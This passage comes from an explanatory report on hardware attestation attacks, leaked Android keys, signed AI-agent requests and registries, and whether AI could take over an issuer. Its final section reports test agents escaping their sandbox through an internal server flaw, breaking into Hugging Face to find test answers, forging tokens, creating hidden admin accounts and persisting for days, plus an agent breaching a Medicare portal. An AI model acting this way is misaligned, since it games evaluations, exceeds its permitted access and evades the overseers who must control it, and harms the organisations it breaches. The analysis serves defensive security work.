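Intel responded by updating its processors' microcode, the built-in instructions that a manufacturer can change after sale. The update gave each machine new attestation keys and a higher version number, so verifiers could tell patched machines from unpatched ones. But *CacheOut* (2020) mentions a follow-up attack, SGAxe, that extracted working attestation keys from a fully updated machine that Intel's system classed as trusted. The Hacker News (2020) reported that Intel would invalidate all the attestation keys it had previously signed.

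Replacing every key at once would lock out owners who hadn't yet installed the update, so Intel allows a grace period before its services mark a machine as out of date. Until that period ends, relying parties may still admit machines with a known flaw. Browser makers face the same trade-off when they set a cut-off date for a certificate authority.

### The physical attacks of 2025

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 used a small circuit board, an interposer, which sits between a server's memory module and its slot.

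| Attack | Systems | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Second-hand electronics | An attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | A module costing under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and keys from a program inside an AMD-protected virtual machine |

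The WireTap figure comes from SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, and the Battering RAM figure comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works.

The attacks exploit a trade-off in the design of server chips. Earlier SGX chips for personal computers encrypted the same data differently on every write, but could protect at most 512 megabytes of memory. To protect up to a terabyte, the manufacturers switched to a method that always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same bytes. Someone watching the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and gradually work out a secret key.

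*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) had the most serious results. The researchers took a key from an Intel machine that had every security fix and the highest trust status. With it they could sign reports for any program on any computer, without any protection. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI workloads unprotected while passing Nvidia's check. A service that admitted agents based on such reports could not have known which program it was dealing with. On AMD's systems, they took keys belonging to software inside the protected machine, which broke the machine's secrecy but did not forge AMD's attestation.

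An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs with tweezers, a soldering iron and outdated measuring instruments. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system, which the owner of a server already has.

Neither Intel nor AMD treated the results as a flaw to fix. Intel (2025) said its memory encryption was never meant to withstand physical attacks and it did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability. It noted that an extra integrity mode on its newer server chips helps against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position on the later attack in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD likewise ruled out mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through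 DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying physical attacks are out of scope.

The manufacturers had stated this limit years earlier. It is reasonable for a large cloud company's data centre, where guards and locked cages keep strangers away from the servers, but much less so where the person being checked owns the machine. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use this hardware to avoid trusting the operator, and that some blockchain networks let anyone with a valid report join from anywhere. An agent's operator would often be in the same position, with the server in its own building and something to gain from a false report.

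### Checking who owns the machine

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change the memory encryption in existing chips. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. The available defence is to check where a machine is, or at least who looks after it.

In Sakurai's design, an organisation such as a cloud company or a bank signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor in its servers. A verifier first checks the ordinary attestation report, then checks whether the identifier in it matches one of these certificates. A forger with a key from a server at home fails the second check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a chip the organisation has not certified. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel systems. The organisation can also revoke a compromised server itself, without waiting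 for the manufacturer.

Intel and AMD have similar schemes, but each works only with its own company's chips, and AMD's seems to be open only to cloud companies. Another proposal, DCEA, relies on a separate security chip and adds hundreds of milliseconds of delay.

All of them again depend on trusting the operator, which many customers had bought the hardware to avoid. The relying party also needs a new trust list of organisations whose buildings it considers secure. If the list contains only a few large cloud companies, it excludes an honest agent on a small firm's own server. Sakurai's scheme also does not protect against an employee with access to an approved data centre or someone who tampers with a server before delivery.

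### AMD's root seeds in 2026

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) attacked AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of server chips with SEV-SNP. The argument about physical access doesn't apply here, because the attack needs no tools, only full control of the server's software. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers against an operator with that control.

AMD had designed the chips so that a flaw in old built-in software would not endanger newer versions. Each chip holds a secret root seed, and each software version gets its own value computed from it. In simplified form, the root seed is *s*₂₅₅, and a hash function *H* produces each lower value from the one above:

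*s*ᵥ₋₁ = *H*(*s*ᵥ)

A chip running version 7 receives *s*₇, the result of hashing the root seed 248 times. Anyone who steals *s*₇ can compute *s*₆ and the values for all earlier versions, but can't reverse the hash to get *s*₈. An attacker who breaks into version 7 therefore can't sign a report that claims version 8.

This protection lasts only as long as the root seed stays secret. Shen and Qin loaded their own code on the chip's security processor through a weakness AMD had disclosed in 2021. They found that AMD had blocked reading the root seed but not writing to where it was stored, which let them recover the seed. They could then forge valid reports for any version, including those that had fixed the original weakness.

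AMD replied in April 2026 that one of its experts did not believe "any action is necessary", because the attack depends on an older vulnerability. That answer is weak, since the version keys exist to stop someone who exploits an old vulnerability from passing off a chip as up to date. Part of the flaw is in code that nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory. A cautious verifier could reject all Milan chips, but that would also shut out their honest owners.

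Each theft yields one chip's seed. Shen and Qin tested only one processor model and did not show that later generations have the same flaw.

### Leaked Android keys

Researchers developed the attacks on server chips, and none of the published work shows that criminals have used them. But people have routinely abused attestation keys from Android phones.

Manufacturers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install an attestation key from Google on each device (Google Security Blog, 2019). Many phones shared the same key so that apps could not use it to track an individual phone. Micay, a developer of the Android variant GrapheneOS, puts the minimum at 100,000 devices per key.

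Some of these keys leaked. Guardsquare, which sells app protection, describes in *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) manufacturers that published keys inside software updates, along with the means to decrypt them. Flaws in phones' secure hardware exposed other keys. People who had modified their phones, often just to customise them, loaded a leaked key to make the phone pass as unmodified.

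Google revokes leaked keys through a public list that relying parties are supposed to check. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* cites community reports that traded keys often last only days to a couple of weeks, which makes many of the keys on sale close to worthless. But revoking a shared key makes every phone with that key fail the check, so if one owner in a batch of 100,000 abuses it, the other 99,999 owners' phones fail too. A-SIT Plus considers the security impact small for most services, because criminals who want to defraud many people find phishing cheaper. It sees the main danger for services that use attestation to decide who gets access, as a gated agent web would.

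Google's remedy was to stop putting shared private keys into phones. In the newer system, each phone generates its own secret, and Google's servers send the phone certificates that generally last up to two months. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, explained that Google could withhold certificates from phones with compromised software and resume once the owner had updated the phone, without permanently revoking a whole batch. Bires expected the system to become mandatory with Android 13, but A-SIT Plus says Android 15 requires it. Older phones keep their factory keys, so both systems remain in use.

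The change made phones more dependent on Google's servers, since a phone that can't renew its certificates will eventually run out of valid ones. It also didn't stop a newer attack that Guardsquare observed, in which many phones forward their attestation requests to one remote phone. If the owner of that phone has tricked its hardware into reporting an unmodified system, it can answer the requests for all the others without anyone copying a key.

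### One chip, one batch or every machine

The damage from a stolen attestation key depends mostly on how many machines it can speak for.

| What the attacker controls | False reports this allows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The key of one identifiable chip | Any program, always under the same chip's identifier | Reject that chip |
| An anonymous or shared key | Any program, apparently from any machine in the group | Reject the group and issue new keys |
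| A verification service | Approval of any machine, at every relying party that uses the service | Stop accepting the service's verdicts |
| A manufacturer's root key | Any program, on any number of invented machines | Replace the root in every verifier |

Even the key of an identifiable chip can serve many forgers, because the owner can copy it and sign reports elsewhere. But all those reports carry the same identifier, so a bank that counts the agents using each identifier can block a processor if 10,000 agents in different countries claim to run on it. Intel and Google avoided such identifiers in their earlier designs because services can also use them to track honest users. Without an identifier, though, the theft of a key is harder to contain.

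An attacker with a manufacturer's root key could invent a new chip for every agent without owning any of the hardware, and counting would no longer help. No theft of such a key appears to have become public. The closest known failure is a flaw in how AMD's chips checked microcode signatures, which Google disclosed in February 2025. According to Unmitigated Risk, the flaw allowed malicious microcode to load on systems with SEV-SNP. Nobody had to steal AMD's signing key, because the chips accepted updates that AMD had never approved. AMD fixed the flaw with updates that raised the version number.

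An error in the verifier's software can have similarly broad effects. Conference Intel's *Breaking Chains*, a second-hand summary of a 2025 conference talk, describes flaws in a Google library for checking Android attestation reports. The flaws let an ordinary key in a phone's memory pass as one held in secure hardware. At one company, bots' share of traffic reportedly fell from 30% to 2% after a fix.

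Replacing a root is slow even when nobody has stolen it. Google introduced a new Android root in 2026, and Bayton warned that any verifier that had not added it by 10 April would reject most modern Android phones. Verifiers also had to keep the old root, because phones with factory keys will use it indefinitely. If someone stole the old root key, relying parties would have to choose between accepting forgeries and rejecting those phones.

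### What a true report leaves out

Even without any theft or flaw, a report covers only what the hardware measured, usually when the program started. Shen and Qin cite an experiment by Takekoshi and colleagues in which a malicious server operator inserted code into a protected virtual machine through configuration tables that the measurement didn't include. Similarly, the phone's secure hardware in *I-HITL* can confirm that the owner's fingerprint matched, but not what was on the screen at the time, so the design has to rely on the app to show the right request.

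For an AI agent, the measurement could cover the model's files, settings and standing instructions. A match would prove that the bank is dealing with the approved model in the approved configuration. It would not reveal what the model will do with the next message it reads, or whether it pursues an aim its developers failed to notice. A hash does not show whether a model is harmful, so somebody has to judge the model by other means before adding its hash to the approved list. If that judgement is wrong, a rogue AI could run on genuine hardware with every security fix installed and produce accurate attestation reports.

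## Who vouches for AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Attestation could show a website which approved program an agent runs, but the schemes that websites adopted in 2025 and 2026 mostly just identify the company or service that sent the request. No single body issues these identities, and anyone with a domain name can publish a key and start signing. But a signature from an unknown domain does little to help a shop decide whether to let the agent in. A few organisations that keep lists of known agents or check signatures for many sites now make much of that decision.

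Cloudflare is the clearest example. Its servers stand between visitors and roughly a fifth of all websites, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic*. The article also cites Cloudflare's figures from June 2026, when automated systems, including search engines and monitoring tools as well as AI agents, made 57.4% of requests for web content. For domains that join its network from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare by default blocks agents acting for users on pages with ads. It also blocks bots without its "Verified" label by default. Owners can change these settings, but a site that keeps them already works much like one in a gated agent web.

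### A signed request, step by step

Website owners used to recognise bots by the name a program gives itself and by its internet address. Anyone can copy a name, and customers of cloud companies constantly share and swap addresses. Web Bot Auth replaces both with a signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version, a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

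Suppose that a shopping agent run from signer.example.com visits a shop at origin.example.com:

1. The agent signs its request with a private key. The signature covers at least the shop's domain name and the URL that leads to the agent's public keys. It also carries a start time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the right public key.
2. The shop reads the URL. If it doesn't already hold the keys, it fetches them from a fixed location at signer.example.com, over an encrypted web connection.
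3. The shop picks the key that matches the fingerprint, then checks the signature and the times.
4. If everything matches, the shop attributes the request to that URL and applies its own rules, which may be to admit the agent, slow it down or block it.

The agent's identity is the URL, so the operator can replace its keys without losing its reputation. This is safe only if the shop records which URL each key came from. If it stored only the keys, an attacker could publish a key under his own domain, use it once, and then sign a request that names somebody else's URL. The shop would recognize the key and attribute the request to that URL's owner. The owner would have no way to notice, because the shop would never contact its server. In Microsoft's 2023 and 2025 flaws, the software similarly accepted a genuine signature without checking whom it entitled the holder to speak for.

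### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at the URL signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol also does not identify the human user or cover delegation, meaning whether a user gave the agent this task.

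The signature may also cover as little as the shop's domain name and the key URL. Anyone who obtains a copy of such a signature can reuse it at the same shop, for any page or action, until it expires. The signature does not cover the body of the request unless the agent adds a hash of it. Without the hash, someone who captured a signed order for one pair of shoes could attach the signature to an order for a hundred. Encryption hides the signature from most outsiders, but not from intermediaries that handle the decrypted request.

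Agents can limit this danger by signing more of the request, and shops can demand a number that works only once. Meunier and Major also recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. The signature in their sample request lasts just over three hours. A day may be acceptable for an agent that only reads public pages, but it is a long time for one that can spend money.

Meunier and Major write in the draft that a missing signature is not evidence about the sender, and that the protocol gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. A site that turns away unsigned agents is applying its own policy or the default of the company that filters its traffic.

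### The certificates and domain names underneath

Web Bot Auth has no certificate authority for agents, but the shop knows the keys belong to signer.example.com only because it fetched them over a connection secured by an ordinary website certificate. Agent identity therefore depends on every certificate authority the shop's software trusts and on the domain name system that directs the shop to the right server.

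A rogue certificate like the one DigiNotar signed for Google could help an attacker substitute an agent's keys. In a hypothetical case, the attacker obtains a false certificate for signer.example.com and poisons the shop's domain name lookup, as the interceptors in Iran probably did in 2011. When the shop next fetches the agent's keys, it reaches the attacker's server, which supplies the genuine public keys and one of the attacker's own. The attacker can then sign requests as the agent. The real agent still works because its keys are included, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

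In their draft, Meunier and Major recommend that a key server sign its answers with each key it lists. The signatures prove possession of the keys, but the attacker can do the same with his own key. A shop that fetched the list directly may also use keys without such proof. They acknowledge that only the encrypted connection establishes authority over the domain.

In 2011 the interceptors had to redirect hundreds of thousands of browsers, but here an attacker has to deceive only the computer that checks agents' signatures. If that computer checks signatures for thousands of shops, deceiving it once could affect them all. Certificate Transparency might not stop the attack, because server software does the checking and, unlike the main browsers, often ignores the public logs. A company that signs for agents should at least watch those logs for unexpected certificates for the domain that hosts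 its keys.

An attacker may not need a rogue certificate, because anyone who takes over the domain or can change one file on its web server can add a key without stealing an existing one. The draft provides no public log of such changes, so a key added for an hour and then removed might leave no trace outside the servers involved.

### Registries of known agents

A signature lets a shop recognise an agent it has dealt with before. To learn about unfamiliar agents, the shop can use an agent registry, which *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) defines as a plain list of URLs. Each URL leads to a "card" on which the operator gives its name, contact details, purpose and expected number of requests. The operator writes the card itself, so the shop has to take most of it on trust.

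In October 2025, Cloudflare and Amazon introduced a registry format for authenticating bots and agents. Anyone can publish a registry, and a shop can combine several. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*, the format works much like the lists of internet addresses that site owners already import. One sample entry links to OpenAI's keys at a chatgpt.com address.

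A registry is closer to a browser's trust list than to an issuer, because it normally holds addresses, not keys. An intruder who changed the list could not forge a listed agent's signature, but could add their own agent or delete a competitor's. Sites that admit only listed agents would then lock out the deleted agent. Guerreiro and colleagues advise registries to sign the list and users to check that signature, but require neither.

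### Cloudflare's directory and trust bands

Cloudflare both keeps a list and enforces it. Its directory, BotBase, opened in July 2026 and covers AI agents, search crawlers and other bots. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two conditions for the Verified label. The operator must identify the bot reliably, through a published list of internet addresses, a domain name lookup or Web Bot Auth. The bot must also behave well, for instance by obeying robots.txt, the file in which site owners tell crawlers which pages to leave alone.

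Laxman's *BotBase for Operators* puts the directory's size at "hundreds of bots" and reports that yearly applications have grown about sevenfold since 2023. Cloudflare's staff used to judge each one by hand. Since August 2026, software has checked for duplicates and tested whether the claimed method of identification works, and staff review only the doubtful cases. This resembles a certificate authority's automatic check that an applicant controls a domain. It can establish that the applicant holds a certain key but not that the applicant is honest. Being listed in the directory is therefore not the same as having the Verified label. According to Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, BotBase can also track badly behaved bots, and an operator that abuses its access loses the label.

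Until July 2026, Cloudflare automatically let through all bots with the Verified label, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. Since then, access has depended on the bot's category, such as search or training, and on which categories the site owner allows.

In 2025 Cloudflare removed the AI search company Perplexity from its list of Verified bots and added rules to detect its crawler, after accusing Perplexity of evading websites' blocks. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), published in October, describes a more gradual method. Software now observes whether each Verified bot obeys robots.txt and slows down when a site replies that it is sending too many requests. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, reports that Cloudflare will use these observations to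 assign each bot a "trust band". Cloudflare plans to publish the bands and later let customers choose how low a bot's band can be before they treat it differently, but has set no date.

These checks address a weakness of credentials, which don't show how an agent behaves after it receives them. The checks are also narrow, so an agent can obey robots.txt and keep to a modest pace while placing fraudulent orders. Trust bands measure behaviour over time, so they would probably react too slowly to catch a thief who had just stolen an agent's key.

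The shared directory can also fail by accident, and one fault can affect many sites that did nothing to cause it. In July 2025 a fault in the Verified Bots feature affected certain Google bots for about 20 hours, according to the copy of Cloudflare's status notice in IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2025). Cloudflare warned that customers might see more traffic classed as automated. IsDown lists the incident as minor, and the notice does not show that any site blocked Google's bots.

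### Visa, Mastercard and their shopping agents

The payment networks act more like traditional issuers. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay cover agents that shop on a cardholder's behalf. Cloudflare announced in October 2025 that it was working with both companies on these schemes. Both build on Web Bot Auth, which American Express also planned to use, but they require the agent's developer to register with the payment network. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that each network would at first host the public keys of its own registered agents. A merchant therefore relies on Visa or Mastercard to confirm that a key belongs to an approved agent.

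Cloudflare can check the signatures for merchants. It fetches the agent's key, confirms that the request has not expired and rejects any request that repeats a recent one-time number. The agent must also declare whether it is browsing or paying. In Lohe and Allen's example, the signature is valid for one hour. These rules are much stricter than the minimum in the IETF draft, and they protect fairly well against the reuse of copied signatures.

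They do not protect against a false registration. An intruder who could add a key to Visa's directory would not have to break into any shop. Cloudflare also planned a single setting that would let a merchant admit every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard, bypassing its other bot filters. Merchants would gain sales they might otherwise block by mistake, but one false entry would let an agent past several defences at once. Payment is a separate step that a network or bank can still refuse, so the false entry alone would not take money from anyone's account.

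### Company directories

Companies' login providers have extended their directories from employees to agents. In May 2025, Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, which gives an agent its own entry in the customer's Entra directory. A month later, Okta announced Cross App Access, which lets a company control through its identity provider which applications an agent may connect to. Previously, employees often approved such connections themselves, and the company might not know about them.

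This gives administrators one place to see their agents and switch them off. It also exposes agents to the provider's weaknesses. A thief with the provider's signing key could forge a token for an agent as easily as for an employee. A flaw like the one found in Entra in 2025 would be at least as serious in a directory that also controls a company's agents.

### AI developers and their fleets

Large AI developers and cloud platforms sign requests for agents that many people use. Amazon's AgentCore, for example, is a platform on which companies build and run agents. In the October 2025 preview, its browser service signed requests with a key belonging to the whole service. Amazon planned to give each customer a separate key once the protocol matured.

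When all customers share one signing key, a website can tell that a request came from Amazon's service but not which customer sent it. If one customer's agent misbehaves, the site can either block the entire service or put up with the agent. Google faced the same choice with the attestation keys shared by whole batches of Android phones. A thief who copied the service's signing key could also impersonate any customer.

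Cloudflare calls such services "intermediaries" and warns that a site may trust the operator without trusting every user behind it. It is experimenting with a way to pass on information about the user. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) shows that the problem was still open in November 2026. It described agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the site and proposed a joint effort to deal with them. Separate keys for every user would make abuse easier to trace, but sites could also use them to track people across the web, so Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individuals.

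### How removal reaches the sites

Each of these bodies can withdraw its approval, but the news travels by different routes.

| Who withdraws approval | What it controls | How removal takes effect | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's operator or AI developer | The keys published at its URL | When each site next refreshes its copy of the keys | Every site that accepts the agent's signature |
| A registry | A list of known agents | When sites fetch the list again, or sooner if the registry notifies them | Sites that choose the registry |
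| Cloudflare | The Verified label and the filtering of traffic | Removal from its "global allowlist" | Roughly a fifth of websites; hundreds of bots |
| Visa or Mastercard | The registration and keys of shopping agents | Deletion from the network's key directory, once checkers stop using saved copies | Merchants that accept the scheme |
| A company's Microsoft or Okta directory | Access to the company's applications | The directory stops issuing tokens; existing ones generally expire on their own | One organisation at a time |

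Web Bot Auth, the first route, defines no revocation, so an operator whose key is stolen can only remove it from the list. In the draft's example, a site may keep its copy of the list for 24 hours, so a site that refreshed its copy just before the operator removed the key may accept forgeries for almost a day. Meunier and Major call short signature lifetimes the only faster remedy. Short lifetimes help against someone who has copied a signature, but a thief with the private key can sign new requests with new dates.

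Guerreiro and colleagues describe a faster option, in which a registry sends subscribers a signed message when an entry is removed. Subscribers then fetch the full list to confirm, so a forged message alone shouldn't remove anyone. Sites have to arrange these messages with each registry individually, and those that don't will only learn of a removal at their next regular check.

Because Cloudflare sits between bots and websites, it can enforce a removal on its own network without waiting for each website to act. Its published rules set no time limit for doing so. A bot can be removed if an attacker controls its internet addresses or if its operator has not fixed security holes. An honest operator can therefore lose access after a break-in, much as the customers of a distrusted certificate authority lose theirs.

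Operators can also become unverifiable without anyone removing them. If the server with an agent's keys goes offline, sites can use their saved copies until these expire. After that, they can no longer attribute the agent's requests to its URL, and this may happen to many sites at about the same time. Meunier and Major advise sites to record such requests as "unverified" rather than forged. This distinction would do little to help a large AI developer if most sites refused unverified agents anyway.

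### The argument over shared gatekeepers

The case for shared gatekeepers is mostly practical. A small shop can perhaps find the keys of ten famous crawlers, but not those of the next million agents, and it has no staff to investigate them. Agent operators would also rather apply once than apply to every website separately. A company that handles traffic to millions of sites can also notice misconduct that looks harmless at any one of them. If Cloudflare's account is right, Perplexity's crawler is an example, since a single publisher could hardly have compared its behavior across sites.

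Critics object to Cloudflare deciding which agents to vouch for. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports the signatures but calls Cloudflare's programme "centralized and curated". It argues that the programme treats agents as better-behaved crawlers and disadvantages new or specialised ones, because a bot has to apply, satisfy Cloudflare's policy and meet a traffic minimum. The critics also see a commercial motive. Websites get the best results inside Cloudflare's network, where the same company checks signatures, applies policy and supplies the statistics.

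Some of this criticism is out of date. Cloudflare's rules of July 2026 mention no minimum traffic, and they merge the former category of "signed agents" into the Verified programme. Cloudflare also publishes its list in the open registry format, so a site can use it on any server or choose another list. The company stresses that site owners make the final decision. Its influence is also limited. John Mueller, a search specialist at Google, said the signals Cloudflare uses to tell crawlers how they may use content had no effect on any crawler.

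Even so, an open format does not spread power if most sites keep the default settings. Operators also have limited ways to challenge a decision. Laxman promised rejected applicants a reason and steps to fix the problem, but a newer copy of Cloudflare's *Verified bots* says the dashboard does not show the reason and tells applicants to contact support. Browser makers are also private gatekeepers, but Google and Mozilla usually explain publicly why they remove a certificate authority, and Mozilla's incident reports are public.

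The security objection is stronger than the commercial one. Lohe and Allen described plans for Cloudflare's development tools to manage the private keys of registered shopping agents. A developer could run an agent on Cloudflare's computers, keep its signing key there and send the agent to a shop for which Cloudflare checks the signature. Cloudflare's staff also helped write both IETF drafts. None of this is improper, and the company may well protect keys better than a small developer would. But an intruder with deep access to such a company might be able to use agents' keys, alter the list of approved agents and influence the check meant to catch forgeries. The web's certificate system usually divides these tasks among certificate authorities, browser makers and log operators.

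### What public bodies have done

Governments have mostly studied the problem so far. In August 2026 the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) for Australia's industry department. The report sorts agent systems by how much governance their members share. In the simplest case, one organisation controls every agent. In a "federated" system, several organisations agree on rules. In an "open environment", agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority, and any governance has to come from many bodies acting separately.

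A merchant that admits only agents registered with Visa is arguably in a federated system, because Visa sets the rules for registration and can remove an agent. At the next website, the same agent may be in an open environment, where it and the site have no agreed rules. Cloudflare's programme supplies some of the missing rules on its own network, but an agent's operator and a website elsewhere have no common authority. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other safety measures depend on. They conclude that as systems become more open, the necessary controls move beyond the reach of the organisation that deploys the agent.

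The report also lists a possible failure that signatures alone cannot prevent, in which populations of agents replicate or "capture shared infrastructure". Registries and signature checkers are shared infrastructure, and they would be attractive targets because whoever controls them decides which other agents get in. Reid and colleagues present such capture as a type of failure to prepare for, not as something that has happened to an identity system.

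In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on how organisations could identify software and AI agents, control what they may do and record their actions. The centre proposed to demonstrate this with existing standards such as OpenID Connect. In the same month, NIST's AI centre started a wider initiative on standards for agents. This work could help companies manage their own agents more consistently, but neither project set up an issuer or a registry for the open web.

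## Could an AI system take over an issuer?

People planned the attacks on DigiNotar, Microsoft and Okta and decided what to do with the access they gained. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers although nobody had told them to. During the break-ins, they stole signing keys, forged login tokens and got a server to sign a token it should have rejected. None of this happened at a certificate authority (CA) or a large identity provider, so it is only indirect evidence of what agents could do to one.

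### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. It ran them as agents in a test environment without direct internet access, and switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents could fetch software packages only through an internal server that ran a program called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found previously unknown flaws in that program and began using them on 8 July to reach the internet. They then searched for the answers to their test on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

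The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents left each other notes on the Artifactory server, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. This suggests they mostly went looking for answers when they could not find a legitimate solution.

They started with login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of the company's production systems. They went from one program on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal chat.

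Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. It published a disclosure on 16 July and informed the police, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the company did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July, nine days after they had entered the production systems and a day after an alert about unusual activity in its research systems.

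Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets, and the company found its published software clean. The agents had changed code in a private repository and triggered an automated workflow there, but the change never reached a released product. OpenAI (2026) added in a 28 July update to its public statement that the agents had used four accounts on other online services. It found no effect on its own customers' data.

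### Other intrusions by agents in 2026

A few weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research public spending on medicines (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had kept access.

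Detection took much longer than at Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline, based on documents tabled in parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security staff had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. They emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for this response and for its models' unauthorised access to Australian government websites.

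In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its agents had entered the business systems of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. People had chosen the target for the agents. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that the agents got in through another company's software in under 12 hours and, by Cathedral's account, reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's reward programme for security researchers. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

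Criminals and spies direct agents too. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an agent framework for testing security, to search the code-sharing site GitHub for application secrets. A company's application uses such a secret to log in to the company's cloud systems, much as Drift used its tokens to reach customer records. The attackers' agents then logged in as the applications and acted inside the organisations that owned them. A stolen application secret can't be used to sign tokens for other organisations, so the attackers needed a new one for each victim. But because the secret is valid, the victim has to detect the intrusion from the application's unusual behaviour.

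Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the tool, mostly to speed up work they already did. One of them, Storm-0940, used ARTEX in an attack on the software supplier ConnectWise and then abused application credentials in many customers' Microsoft 365 systems, according to Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes another group, whose agents used compromised application identities to explore Microsoft's cloud, delete resources and look for more credentials.

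### Theft, false signing and lasting control

"Taking over an issuer" can mean three things of very different difficulty.

| What the AI has to do | Closest case with human intruders | Closest case with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | Okta's support files, 2023 | Hugging Face and the exposed application secrets, 2026 |
| Make an issuer sign something false | DigiNotar, 2011 | OpenAI's internal Artifactory server, June 2026 |
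| Keep control while the staff believe the issuer is sound | DigiNotar, for nine days after the first rogue certificate | The same Artifactory server, for nine days |

Agents have stolen secrets, some of them more valuable than a password. On 12 July an agent used signing material from Hugging Face's production systems to forge a login token, then used the token to download a private file from a user's account. The next day, agents obtained the key that OpenAI's Artifactory server used to sign administrator tokens, and forged one. Storm-0558 also forged tokens with Microsoft's key in 2023, on a much larger scale.

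Earlier, on 26 June, the agents had sent the Artifactory server a forged administrator token with an invalid signature and asked for a renewal. Because of a flaw nobody knew about, the server returned a token with the same powers and a valid signature. The agents did not need a copy of the signing key, just as DigiNotar's intruder did not need one to use its signing module. Special hardware might have stopped the agents from copying the key in July, but it would not have prevented the June signing, because the server itself approved the request.

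This server was an issuer only in a very limited sense, because it issued tokens for its own users and was the only relying party that accepted them. Far more relying parties accept a CA's signature, though the public certificate logs make a false certificate easier to spot.

#### Nine days of control

The closest thing to a precedent for lasting control happened on the same server. After 26 June the agents created their own administrator account and installed scripts that let them run commands. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that the test could continue. They discovered the account on 5 July, after the agents had crashed the server by overloading it.

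OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By 13 July, agents had the signing key. On 19 July, agents based on a different research model found the key and code for forging tokens where earlier agents had left them, in a part of the server's storage that anyone on the server could read. These agents made themselves administrators too, and did not need to hide a program on the server because they could produce new credentials at any time. Responders eventually removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

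CISA had seen the same problem after SolarWinds, when intruders could return because they had registered their own login system with a victim's cloud service. A repair that misses one key or one extra issuer may leave the intruder in control. One group of agents can also leave working tools for another group it has had no contact with, so shutting down the first group does not end the intrusion.

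#### What hiding would take

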